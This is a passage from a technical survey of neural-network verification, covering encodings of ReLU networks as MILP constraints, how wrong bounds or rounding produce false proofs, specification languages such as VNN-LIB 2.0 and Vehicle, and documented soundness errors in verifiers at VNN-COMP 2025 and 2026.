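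Certificate checkers can also be wrong. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) translated the conditions for a valid VIPR certificate into formulas for an SMT solver. This method confirmed all 106 certificates in a benchmark set and detected forged certificates that the standard checker, viprchk, accepts. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* lists a verified alternative, cake_vipr. Its correctness proof extends to the machine code, like that of the SAT checker cake_lpr.

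### What each solver can hand to a checker

| Solver | Evidence for "no solution" | Work of the checker | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | List of clauses in DRAT or LRAT | Unit propagation | Translation into clauses |
| BDD package | Clausal proof, if the package writes one | Unit propagation | Most packages return only a diagram |
| SMT | Clausal proof with a reason for each theory lemma | Propagation and the rules of each theory | Solvers and checkers support only some of the rules |
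| LP | One multiplier for each constraint | One weighted sum, with controlled rounding | Needs finite variable bounds if the multipliers are approximate |
| MILP | Tree of cases with multipliers at the leaves | Weighted sums, rounding and case distinctions | Presolve; commercial solvers write no such tree |

For a ReLU network, the last three rows are closely related. Once a case fixes which neurons are active, only linear constraints remain, so a list of multipliers can refute that case. SMT and MILP solvers differ mainly in how they record the split into cases. A network verifier that runs its own search can produce the same kind of evidence, as Marabou does with its proof trees.

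## Turning a network and its property into a formula

A certificate covers only the constraints the solver received, so even a perfect check will miss a mistake in how they were written. For a neural network, a program called the encoder generates these constraints from the network file, the property and bounds on each neuron's input. A network with one input and two neurons has few enough constraints that we can write them all out and deliberately introduce mistakes.

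### Big-M constraints for two neurons

Let the network be

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

The output y is 0 for negative x, equals x for x between 0 and 0.5, and is 0.5 for larger x. The property y < 0.6 therefore holds, and the violation query y ≥ 0.6 has no solution.

To express a ReLU in linear constraints, the encoder needs bounds l and u on the neuron's sum z, with l ≤ z ≤ u and l < 0 < u. The big-M encoding describes the output a with a variable d, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

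- a ≥ z
- a ≥ 0
- a ≤ z − l(1 − d)
- a ≤ ud

If d = 1, then a ≥ z and a ≤ z, so a = z and the neuron is on. If d = 0, then a ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, so a = 0 and the neuron is off. The "M" stands for a large constant that ensures a constraint has no effect in one of the two cases. Here the constants are −l and u.

The sum of the first neuron is x, which lies between −1 and 1. The sum of the second is x − 0.5, which lies between −1.5 and 0.5. The full encoding is

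- a₁ ≥ x, a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≤ x + 1 − d₁, a₁ ≤ d₁
- a₂ ≥ x − 0.5, a₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ≤ x − 0.5 + 1.5(1 − d₂), a₂ ≤ 0.5d₂
- y = a₁ − a₂, −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y ≥ 0.6

A MILP solver first lets d₁ and d₂ take any value from 0 to 1. Since a₁ is at most x + 1 − d₁ and at most d₁, it is at most their average, (x + 1)/2. The best choice for a₂ is the larger of 0 and x − 0.5. So y can reach (x + 1)/2 when x is below 0.5, and 1 − x/2 when x is above it. The relaxation's maximum is therefore 0.75, at x = 0.5. The true maximum is 0.5, so a verifier that stopped here could not prove the property.

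Splitting on d₁ settles the question:

- If d₁ = 0, then a₁ ≤ 0 and a₂ ≥ 0, so y ≤ 0. Together with y ≥ 0.6 this gives 0 ≥ 0.6.
- If d₁ = 1, then a₁ ≤ x and a₂ ≥ x − 0.5, so y ≤ 0.5. Together with y ≥ 0.6 this gives 0 ≥ 0.1.

Each contradiction is a Farkas certificate, and the solver never has to branch on d₂.

### A bound that is too tight

The encoder computes the bounds before the solver starts. Suppose a bug gives the first neuron an upper bound of 0.4 instead of 1. The constraint a₁ ≤ d₁ then becomes a₁ ≤ 0.4d₁. Because a₁ ≥ x must also hold, no x above 0.4 satisfies the constraints.

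The query y ≥ 0.45 is unsatisfiable because the constraints give a₁ ≤ 0.4 and a₂ ≥ 0, so y is at most 0.4. A correct solver will report this, and a correct checker will confirm the contradiction 0 ≥ 0.05. But the network outputs 0.5 at x = 0.5, so the "verified" property y < 0.45 is false.

Even a small error in a bound can cause trouble. To find an upper bound on a weighted sum of inputs, the simplest method multiplies each weight by whichever end of the input's range gives the larger product, and adds the results. If the processor rounds these operations to the nearest number, the computed upper bound may lie slightly below the true maximum. Directed rounding prevents this. If an LP solver computes the bounds, the encoder can instead use the safe-bound formula of Neumaier and Shcherbina. The bounds of later layers depend on those of earlier ones, so an error near the input can spread through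 the rest of the network.

Treating a neuron as stable carries the same risk. If the encoder wrongly classifies the first neuron as always off, it writes a₁ = 0 without a case distinction. The constraints then imply y ≤ 0, so every query that requires a positive output becomes unsatisfiable.

### A bound that is too loose

An upper bound of 2 on the first neuron would also be correct. The two cases d₁ = 0 and d₁ = 1 would still describe the neuron exactly, but the maximum of the relaxation would rise from 0.75 to 1, so the solver might have to split more often.

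Very loose bounds can also change a floating-point solver's answer. Suppose the bounds on the first neuron are −10⁶ and 10⁶, and the solver accepts values within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number. The solver then treats d₁ = 0.00001 as 0, meaning the neuron is off, but the constraint a₁ ≤ 10⁶d₁ still allows the neuron to output 10. At x = −1 the network's output is 0, but the solver may report y = 10 as a violation of the property.

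Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* describes this effect in the solver, whose default tolerance for whole numbers is 10⁻⁵. Reducing the constant from 10⁶ to 10³ reduces the leak from about 10 to 0.01. The effect, which Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* calls "trickle flow", also occurs with moderate constants. In *Unexpected rouding errors* (2015), a discussion among Gurobi users, Renan Garcia calculated that a variable in one user's model could reach 0.045 while its switch still counted as 0.

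Running the network at x = −1 shows that the alarm is false, but the verifier still has no proof. A smaller tolerance may help, but it can also cause a more dangerous error, a false proof. AIMMS's *GUROBI MIP Integrality*, from the manual of a modelling program that calls Gurobi, warns that Gurobi may falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible if the tolerance is too small. If that problem is a violation query, the verifier takes the result as proof that the property holds. Tighter bounds are safer, provided they are correct. The encoder can also state the condition "if d = 0, then a = 0" directly as an indicator constraint, which needs no large constant. According to Gurobi, this may give more accurate solutions but often takes longer.

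Answers to queries close to the true maximum are unreliable even with good bounds. In the example, y ≥ 0.5000001 has no exact solution, but x = 0.5 misses it by 10⁻⁷, which is within Gurobi's default constraint tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Gurobi warns that different algorithms may return opposite answers on such models. Presolve can also reverse the answer, because fixing a variable removes the tolerance on that variable.

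### False alarms and false proofs

An encoding describes a set of pairs of inputs and outputs. Extra pairs can cause false alarms, and missing pairs can cause false proofs. Many mistakes add some pairs and remove others, so the same mistake can have either effect, depending on the query. Suppose the encoder drops the second neuron, so that y = ReLU(x). The query y ≥ 0.6 then has the false solution x = 0.8. But the query "x ≥ 0.8 and y ≤ 0.5" becomes unsatisfiable, although the real network outputs y = 0.5 at x = 0.8.

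| Part of the encoding | Can cause a false alarm | Can cause a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron bounds | Very loose bounds and a solver with tolerances | Bounds that exclude reachable values |
| Curved functions | Lines that enclose the curve | A line that replaces the curve |
| Folded or merged layers | Wrong weights | Wrong weights |
| Input region | Impossible inputs included | Radius too small because of wrong units |
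| Comparison of scores | Ties wrongly counted as violations | Ties wrongly left out |
| Conversion of the network | A different function | A different function |

#### Sigmoid, softmax and attention

Linear constraints cannot describe a curve exactly. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises from 0.5 at z = 0 to 0.881 at z = 2 and lies above the straight line between these points. At z = 1, the curve is at 0.731 and the line is at 0.690. If the encoder replaces the curve with the line, the query "z ≤ 1 and σ(z) ≥ 0.72" becomes unsatisfiable, although z = 1 satisfies the original query.

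A sound encoder uses the line only as a lower limit and adds an upper limit, such as the tangent to the curve at z = 1, so that the true value always lies between the two lines. This makes the encoding less precise. At z = 2, for example, the tangent allows values up to 0.928.

Softmax turns a network's scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential eˢ of each score s by the sum of all the exponentials. It preserves the order of the scores, so an encoder can omit a final softmax if the property concerns only the winning label. If the property concerns the probability itself, the encoder has to account for softmax. With two labels, the winner has a probability of at least 0.9 exactly when its lead in score is at least ln 9, or about 2.1972. A violation is therefore a lead smaller than ln 9. Rounding this limit down to 2.19 in the query excludes some violations, while rounding it up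 to 2.2 adds false ones.

In attention, the mechanism by which transformer networks weight the parts of an input, softmax sits inside the network and cannot be omitted. Attention also multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. For u and v between 0 and 1, linear constraints can enclose the product:

max(0, u + v − 1) ≤ uv ≤ min(u, v).

At u = v = 0.5 the product is 0.25, but the constraints allow any value from 0 to 0.5. This slack is safe, though it can accumulate over many products.

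According to Cordeiro and colleagues, developers usually write a separate module for each new type of layer or activation function, and this work is repetitive and error-prone. Even ReLU, leaky ReLU and the absolute value typically get separate modules, although they need almost the same code.

#### Folded and merged layers

Batch normalisation rescales a neuron's sum with constants that the network stores during training. After training, it computes

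γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + δ) + β,

where μ and σ² are a stored mean and variance, γ and β are learned, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If z = wx + b, an encoder can fold this step into the preceding layer by using the new weight and constant

w′ = γw/√(σ² + δ) and b′ = γ(b − μ)/√(σ² + δ) + β.

In exact arithmetic, the folded network computes the same function as the original. If the encoder omits δ and the variance is 3δ, the new weight is about 15% too large. Even a correct fold rounds w′ and b′, which introduces a small difference.

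Engineers have also merged networks. To prove that an output never falls when an input rises, a verifier has to compare two runs of the same network, but version 1.0 of VNN-LIB allowed only one network per query. Roy and colleagues explain that users therefore combined the copies into a single ONNX file before verification, so the verifier read a different file from the one that ran in the product. Verifiers also could not reuse the bounds from one copy for the other.

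#### Input regions, ties and labels

Many networks take scaled inputs. Suppose the software converts a pixel's brightness p, between 0 and 1, to (p − 0.5)/0.25 before passing it to the network. A change of 0.1 in brightness is then a change of 0.4 in the network's input. If the encoder uses 0.1 as the radius in the network's units, the formula covers brightness changes of only up to 0.025 and may miss violations outside that range.

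The region must also contain only valid images. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) defines it as all images within distance ε of the original whose pixels lie between 0 and 1. Without the limits on pixel values, the solver could change a pixel from 0.95 to 1.05 and report an invalid image.

Ties between scores matter because the definition of robustness may or may not permit them. For the example network, the property y ≤ 0.5 holds and y < 0.5 fails. The queries for violations of these properties are y > 0.5 and y ≥ 0.5, respectively. MILP solvers do not accept strict inequalities, so an encoder typically writes y ≥ 0.5 for both. The solver then finds y = 0.5, which is a false alarm for the first property and a real violation of the second. If the encoder instead adds a margin and writes y ≥ 0.501, the solver finds no violation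 and wrongly proves the second property. Jia and Rinard require the correct label to have a strictly higher score and assume that no two labels tie.

A network violates the robustness property if any other label beats the correct one, so the query joins these cases with "or" in Kaulen and colleagues' account of the 2025 verifier competition. With "and", the query would have a solution only if every other label beat the correct one at the same input, which is far rarer.

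Forgetting to negate the property can reverse the verdict. Suppose a user wants to prove y ≥ 0.6, which the example network violates at every input. The correct query is the negation, y < 0.6. If the user submits y ≥ 0.6 instead, the solver correctly reports "unsatisfiable", and the user wrongly concludes that the property holds.

### What the files mean

The encoder reads the network from an ONNX file, so it has to interpret the file the same way other programs do. Cordeiro and colleagues cite the ONNX documentation for convolution, an operation that slides a small grid of weights over an image. The documentation's only description of what convolution does is that it "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output", where a tensor is a grid of numbers. For other operations, it refers readers to libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch.

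Convolution, for example, has two definitions. The mathematical one reverses the order of the weights before multiplying, while neural network libraries normally do not. With inputs 1, 2, 3 and weights 1, 0, the library version gives 1, 2 and the mathematical one gives 2, 3. A developer who used the mathematical definition would therefore encode a different network.

Cordeiro and colleagues identify manual conversion to ONNX as a possible source of errors, but they report no false proof traced to it. In 2024, a working group began defining the meaning of part of ONNX for safety-related systems. According to Roy and colleagues, the group had not announced a release date by May 2026.

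VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the missing definition a parameter. Roy and colleagues introduce a "network theory", a list of everything a model format has to define before a query can have a meaning. The list includes the available number types, the numbers each type contains, the results of operations such as addition and comparison, and the function a model file computes. Given these definitions, a query is satisfiable exactly when some choice of inputs makes all its assertions true.

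Each version of ONNX's operation set has its own network theory. The solver reads the version from the model file and should stop with an error if a query's files have different versions. Roy and colleagues checked the consistency of the whole definition in the theorem prover Agda. Developers can now state precisely what it means for a verifier to process a query correctly, but to prove something about ONNX networks, they still have to assume some meaning for ONNX itself.

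The new version also makes the arithmetic explicit. A query declares the type of an input, such as float32, float64 or real. With float32, the solver must reason about 32-bit floating-point numbers. With real, it may treat the network as a function on the real numbers, and whoever writes the query accepts that the result may be false for the running program. Queries in version 1.0 could not specify which arithmetic to use.

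Type checking catches a query that refers to an eleventh label of a ten-label network, but it cannot catch every mix-up. VNN-LIB 2.0 matches the inputs in the query to those in the model file by order and ignores their names, so that the query still works if the model's inputs are renamed. If a new export swaps two inputs of the same type and size, the query will still pass the type checker but will apply each input's constraints to the other.

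### From metres to network inputs

Engineers usually care about a system that contains a network, and they state the system's requirements in units such as metres. The network's inputs, however, are scaled numbers without units. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difficulty of connecting the two. For example, the software may represent a yes/no input as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Checking the two values as separate cases is exact but slow when there are many such inputs. Most users therefore allow every number from 0 to 1, so the solver may return a violation at a meaningless value such as 0.97.

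The programming language Vehicle is an attempt to close this gap. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) observe in *Vehicle* that developers otherwise write the same specification three times, for training, the verifier and the theorem prover, and must rely on their own judgement that the three versions agree. With Vehicle, they write it once, in the units of the problem, and a compiler produces all three.

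One example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line. The network receives the current reading s′ and the previous reading s, and returns a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The car must never leave the road if the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres.

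The proof rests on one condition for the network:

if |s′| ≤ 3.25 and |s| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2s′ − s| < 1.25.

To see why this is enough, let p and p′ be the car's last two positions, v its velocity between them and w the wind speed, so that p′ = p + v + w. With a new wind speed w′, the next position is

p″ = p′ + (v + c) + w′ = 2p′ − p + c + (w′ − w).

Sensor errors can make 2p′ − p differ from 2s′ − s by up to 0.75. The change in wind adds at most 1. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, so the car is still on the road. The next reading is then below 3.25, so the same argument applies at the next time step. Daggitt and colleagues proved this in Agda by induction over the time steps.

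The network takes inputs between 0 and 1, so the specification includes the scaling function (x + 4)/8. A range of −3.25 to 3.25 metres becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625 after scaling. If a user entered −3.25 and 3.25 without scaling them, the query would cover positions from −30 to 22 metres, and the verifier would probably report violations far from the road.

The whole proof consists of three statements:

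1. The car stays on the road with any controller that meets the condition in metres.
2. Any network that meets the scaled condition also meets the condition in metres, once the scaling function is in place.
3. This particular network meets the scaled condition.

A theorem prover suits the first statement and a network verifier suits the third, while Vehicle's compiler has to handle the second. The verifier is necessary because theorem provers scale poorly to large networks. Daggitt and colleagues put the largest network that anyone had verified entirely in a theorem prover at a few hundred neurons, whereas specialised verifiers have handled networks with millions.

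The trusted base of the final claim thus includes the verifier, Vehicle's compiler, and the assumption that the car's software uses the same scaling function as the specification.

CAISAR, another specification platform, is built on the language WhyML. Cordeiro and colleagues report that it can pass one specification to many more verifiers than Vehicle can, and let several of them work together. Vehicle has a more expressive type system, which can check input dimensions before verification starts.

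### A correct formula for the wrong property

An encoder can be correct even if its formula doesn't express the property people intended. People want a network to give the same label to images that look the same to a person. The usual formula instead covers the region of images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, note that a very small region may not reflect how robust the network is. In a very large one, some images differ so much from the original that a different label would be reasonable.

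No choice of ε makes the two properties agree. If a white digit on a black background moves by one pixel, a person sees the same digit, but pixels along its edge change from 0 to 1, so the moved image lies outside the region for every ε below 1. Now suppose a pedestrian in a dark photograph is only 0.08 brighter than the background. With ε = 0.1, the region also contains an image without the pedestrian. A network that is robust there has to give both images the same label, so a proof of robustness would show that it mislabels one of them.

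Other measures of distance have similar problems. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If every pixel of a 784-pixel image becomes 0.1 brighter, the distance is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning seven black pixels white gives a smaller distance, √7 or about 2.65, although the change may be easier to see.

It is also unclear which images the property should cover. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a specification should only concern inputs the network will receive in operation, but this set usually has no mathematical definition. Developers approximate it by small regions around the training examples. A proof for all these regions does not cover a new photograph outside them.

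No certificate or proof can detect this kind of mismatch. People who know the application have to judge it, which is easier when the specification is short. But in VNN-LIB 1.0, the one-line definition of robustness for an image classifier grows to a couple of thousand lines.

### Testing and proving an encoder

Developers can test an encoder by running the original network on an input, fixing the same input in the constraints and solving for the output. If the constraints have no solution, or exclude the network's output by more than rounding can explain, the encoder can cause false proofs. The bound of 0.4 in the example fails this test at x = 0.5. If the encoder is meant to be exact, the smallest and largest outputs that the constraints allow for that input should also be equal.

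In the example, 30% of the inputs lie above 0.4, so a few random tests would find the error. In a network with hundreds of inputs, a wrong bound may exclude only a small region that random inputs almost never reach. It helps to search for inputs that make each neuron's sum as high or as low as possible, and to compare those sums with the bounds.

Tests with known answers check the whole chain, including the negation of the property. A developer can pick an input, compute the output and write a property that this output violates. If the verifier reports "holds", it is wrong. Another quick test is to remove the network from the query and check whether the input conditions alone have a solution. If they have none, perhaps because someone swapped a lower and an upper limit, the verifier will "prove" every property.

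False alarms are easier to find, because developers can run the network on the input the solver returned. The organisers of the 2025 verifier competition did this with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing ONNX files. Kaulen and colleagues report that some tools gave no output for their counterexamples, or gave one that differed from ONNX Runtime's. Such a difference may come from rounding as well as from an encoding error. The organisers ignored the tools' outputs and judged only the inputs. ONNX Runtime reads the same file as the verifier, so this check cannot reveal a mistake in converting the trained network to ONNX. To find such a mistake, developers have to compare the file with the network in the original training program.

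A proof can cover all inputs at once. For a single neuron, the theorem to prove is

if l ≤ z ≤ u, then a = max(0, z) exactly when some d in {0, 1} satisfies the four big-M constraints.

One direction follows from the two cases d = 1 and d = 0 above. For the other direction, we set d = 1 if z is positive and d = 0 otherwise. When d = 1, a ≤ ud holds because z ≤ u. When d = 0, a ≤ z − l(1 − d) holds because l ≤ z. Induction over the layers extends the result to the whole network.

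The wrong bound of 0.4 violates this theorem's assumption that z ≤ u, so the theorem does not apply. A proof about an encoder therefore also has to cover the code that computes the bounds, or the verifier has to supply separate evidence for every bound it uses.

Researchers have formalised neural networks in Isabelle and Imandra, and piecewise linear activation functions in Coq. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this research as largely isolated from mainstream network verifiers. Roy and colleagues offer their Agda definition of VNN-LIB 2.0 as a basis for proofs about verifiers and the tools that write queries for them.

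## Wrong verdicts found in network verifiers

Researchers have found false proofs from several well-known network verifiers, some caused by rounding and others by programming errors. They found these false proofs by searching for violations near the point where a verifier's verdict changes, by training networks to contain a known violation, and by running many tools on the same problems.

### Rounding errors in MIPVerify and CROWN

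In 2020, Jia and Rinard looked for false "robust" verdicts from MIPVerify, which passes its violation queries to the MILP solver Gurobi. They trained one small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and another on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. From each set they took 32 test images that MIPVerify had declared robust, with ε = 0.1 for the digits and ε = 2/255 for the photographs. They ran the networks with five implementations of convolution in the machine-learning library PyTorch, giving 320 cases.

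Their method darkens an image to the point where MIPVerify's verdict is about to change from "robust" to "not robust". It then uses MIPVerify to find an image in the region whose two highest scores are almost equal, and makes tiny random changes to that image until rounding in one of the implementations changes the label. The method found a counterexample to a "robust" verdict in 82 cases:

| Implementation | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
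|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |
| Total | 16 | 66 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, and it accounts for 32 of the 82 counterexamples. In 18 cases, the almost tied image already had the wrong label before any random changes. The method failed when MIPVerify ran out of time before finding a close tie, or when MIPVerify's arithmetic differed too much from the implementation's.

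The method deliberately picks images at the edge of MIPVerify's verdict, so these figures are not an error rate for ordinary images. They matter most when an opponent can choose the input. They also don't show whether MIPVerify's verdicts were false for the real-number model, since the rounding that changed the label may have happened in PyTorch. Zombori and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that rounding inside a MILP solver can also make a verifier miss real violations.

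Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, a network verifier that does not use a MILP solver. CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and carries the resulting linear bounds through the network. This over-approximation makes CROWN incomplete. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones, while MIPVerify declared all the darkened digits robust. The looseness of CROWN's bounds happened to protect it from wrong verdicts here.

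That margin is no protection if an opponent can choose the network's weights. When a neuron is always on, its ReLU has no effect, so a verifier can merge two layers into one:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

Two expressions that are equal in exact arithmetic can differ when a computer rounds them. Jia and Rinard built a network in which every ReLU neuron except the last is always on. The largest sum the last neuron can receive is 0, so its output u is always 0. Label A has the score u and label B has the score 10⁻⁷, so B always scores higher in exact arithmetic, and CROWN proved this. Yet for each of the five implementations, Jia and Rinard found an input on which rounding pushed u above 10⁻⁷ and changed the label.

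An attacker can hide a suspiciously small score of 10⁻⁷ by multiplying both scores by 10⁷ and clipping the results to the range from −2 to 2. The exact scores are then 0 and 1, but a rounding error of 2 × 10⁻⁷ in u raises label A's score to 2. Such an attack is possible when, for example, a buyer uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a supplier's network.

Bound propagation like CROWN's has since become the leading method. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the best tools combine it with branch and bound and run it on graphics cards. The winner, α,β-CROWN, still uses a MILP solver for some smaller networks. α,β-CROWN computes with 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers, so rounding in the bounds now matters at least as much as rounding in Gurobi.

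### Networks with planted counterexamples

A verifier may also be wrong because of an ordinary programming error. To find such errors, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (*SoundnessBench*, 2024) trained networks to have known violations. For each problem, they picked a random point near the edge of the region, where every input value differs from the original by at least 98% of ε. They trained the network to mislabel this point and to correctly label every other input that an automatic attack tried in the region.

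The planted counterexample has to be hard to find because most verifiers run a quick attack before they attempt a proof. If the attack succeeds, the verifier correctly reports a violation without running the faulty proof code. Zhou and colleagues therefore discarded every problem in which a much stronger attack, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, found a violation. This left 206 planted counterexamples in 26 networks. They also included problems without planted counterexamples, so that developers could not assume the answer was always "violated".

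Three of the four verifiers tested gave false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its average. Both tools can split a problem by whether a neuron is on or off, or by dividing the input region. When splitting by neuron, each tool wrongly verified 10 of the 20 average-pooling problems that had hidden counterexamples. Dividing the input region reduced this to seven for α,β-CROWN and four for NeuralSAT. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified 29 of the 30 problems on three other networks, one with a curved activation function and two small vision transformers. PyRAT gave no false proofs, but it could not process the transformers.

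The average-pooling error came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. The library computed them as if the pooling window always moved by its own width. With the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and a window of two, that gives the averages 1.5 and 3.5. A network that moves the window one place at a time also produces the average 2.5, so the library's bounds were for a different layer. The developers of auto_LiRPA corrected the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases, and both verifiers adopted the correction.

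Nobody has established the cause of Marabou's errors, but its developers suspect its connection to the part of Gurobi that handles quadratic constraints. The 2024 version gave no false proof on the network with the curved activation function. It no longer supported vision transformers, which had accounted for the larger part of the problem, so the test could not show whether those errors had been fixed.

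Giving no false proofs on this benchmark is weak evidence that a verifier is sound if it rarely finishes, because a tool that times out on a problem cannot give a false proof of it. Each tool had 100 seconds per problem. On the networks with two convolutional layers, no tool proved more than a third of the problems without planted violations.

SAT problems with known answers provide another test. In a benchmark called SAT ReLU, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas and turned each into a small ReLU network. Every variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The clause a ∨ ¬b, for example, can be encoded as the neuron max(0, b − a). When the inputs are 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The function x − max(0, 2x − 1) is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1, so it can rule out inputs in between. The network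 then violates its property exactly when the formula is satisfiable. This test covers all of a verifier's code for simple ReLU networks, but none of its code for average pooling or transformers.

### Errors that several tools share

Most verification problems have no known answer, so people often take agreement between tools as confirmation. However, tools that share code can agree on a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT used the same library to compute bounds, and its average-pooling error led them to agree on 10 false proofs when both split on neurons.

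Suppose two verifiers share a library that causes a false proof on one problem in 1,000, and each tool's own code causes one on another one in 1,000. Each tool alone is then wrong on about two problems in 1,000. Both are wrong together on about one in 1,000, because every error in the library affects both. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about four problems in a million.

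Verifiers often share components. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier in the 2026 competition, is also built on auto_LiRPA. Six of the 13 tools in that competition use or can use Gurobi.

Agreement between tools also offers little protection on hard problems, because most tools give no answer. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that every property in a benchmark of vision transformers held, and no other participant found a violation. Marabou's results were later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver, according to Zhou and colleagues. In 2025, the tools still found no violations in the benchmark. α,β-CROWN reported "holds" on 125 of the 200 problems and PyRAT on 83, so PyRAT could not confirm at least 42 of α,β-CROWN's proofs.

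### Penalties and tolerances in VNN-COMP 2025

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer, deducts 150 for a wrong one, and gives none for "unknown". A tool that is unsure whether a property holds therefore gains on average by answering "holds" if the chance that someone will refute that answer is below 1 in 16.

In 2025 the organisers used ONNX Runtime to check claimed violations. Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so an input that violated the property on a participant's machine might not do so on the organisers'. They published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted a violation if the output missed it by no more than 10⁻⁶. The following table shows how many main-track answers the organisers counted as incorrect, along with Ladner and colleagues' figures for 2026.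 A dash means the tool did not take part.

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| Bright, n2v, Vibecheck | – | – | 0 |

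The figures without tolerance omit many false proofs. The 2025 competition included 50 SoundnessBench problems, all with a violation, so "holds" was always wrong. Without the tolerance, NeuralSAT earned points for 12 "holds" answers and CORA for 18. The organisers counted all 30 as errors when they applied the tolerance.

On another benchmark, with 200 image-classification problems, NNV earned points for 190 "holds" answers and α,β-CROWN for 29 violations, so both tools must have received points for contradictory answers on at least 19 problems. With the tolerance, the organisers rejected 19 of NNV's answers, and NNV fell from first place to a score of −1,140. For some larger networks, NNV uses a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Answers from this method count as proofs in the scoring, but NNV's developers do not state which answers depended on it.

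The tolerance can also lead the organisers to penalise a correct answer. For the example network of the previous section, the property y < 0.5000001 holds, but the organisers would accept the near miss at x = 0.5 as a counterexample and penalise every tool that had proved the property. Some of the additional errors in the second column, such as PyRAT's two, may therefore be correct proofs of properties that hold by a very small margin.

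SobolBox has many errors in both columns because it reports "holds" without proving it. It samples the network's outputs, uses optimisation to search for more extreme ones, and reports "holds" if none violates the property. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. The 2025 competition included 1,080 problems about classifying sentences, and α,β-CROWN found violations in 647 of them. Without tolerance, SobolBox still earned points for 795 "holds" results on these problems, although at most 433 of the properties could have held.

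### Results from 2026

For 2026 the organisers tightened the test for counterexamples. The input must lie exactly within the allowed region, and a fixed version of ONNX Runtime must compute an output that exactly violates the property. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the input still earns its points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that answered "holds". Ladner and colleagues call this rule a compromise. It protects correct proofs of properties that hold only narrowly, but two contradictory answers can still both earn points, and a false proof may go unpenalised if the only known counterexample is this close.

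The 2026 error counts cover both false proofs and invalid or missing counterexamples. Agate had 955 errors, many of which its developer, David Shriver, traced to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. On the sentence-classification benchmark, Agate had 661 errors and no accepted counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 662 violations. This is consistent with Agate finding real violations but reporting them incorrectly. The same benchmark accounts for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 errors and 54 of nnenum's 58, but the published tables do not separate false proofs from bad counterexamples.

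The revised SoundnessBench mixes problems that contain planted violations with ordinary problems. No tool earned points for more than 14 "holds" answers out of 60. CORA, which had given 18 false proofs on the 2025 version, answered "holds" on 14 problems without an error. NeuralSAT made eight errors. α,β-CROWN made its only main-track error on this benchmark, which its own team had proposed.

A record without errors can mean that a tool is sound, or that nobody found a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and solved 3,108 problems in the main track without an error. SobolBox's results are a reason to be cautious about such records, since it earned points for 204 "holds" answers in 2026 with only two errors while still using sampling. On benchmarks where most properties hold, a good guess receives the same score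 as a proof. The organisers have said they will explore judging results against known answers where these exist, and in the longer term they want tools to supply proofs.

### Remedies for rounding inside the verifier

More careful arithmetic can remove false proofs caused by rounding, but it would not have prevented the average-pooling error, because the bounds were for the wrong layer.

The easiest remedy is a safety margin. A user might verify a network for ε = 0.1 but claim robustness only for ε = 0.09999, or require the correct label to win by at least 0.001. The second margin would probably have made MIPVerify reject most of the borderline images in Jia and Rinard's experiment, since their method looked for near ties. But a margin guarantees robustness only if someone has proved that the total rounding error is smaller than the margin. In the network with the scaled scores, label B wins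 by 1 in exact arithmetic, and rounding still reverses the result. A margin also doesn't help when the verifier returns "not a number", as MIPVerify did for networks with some connections removed in a study that Jia and Rinard cite.

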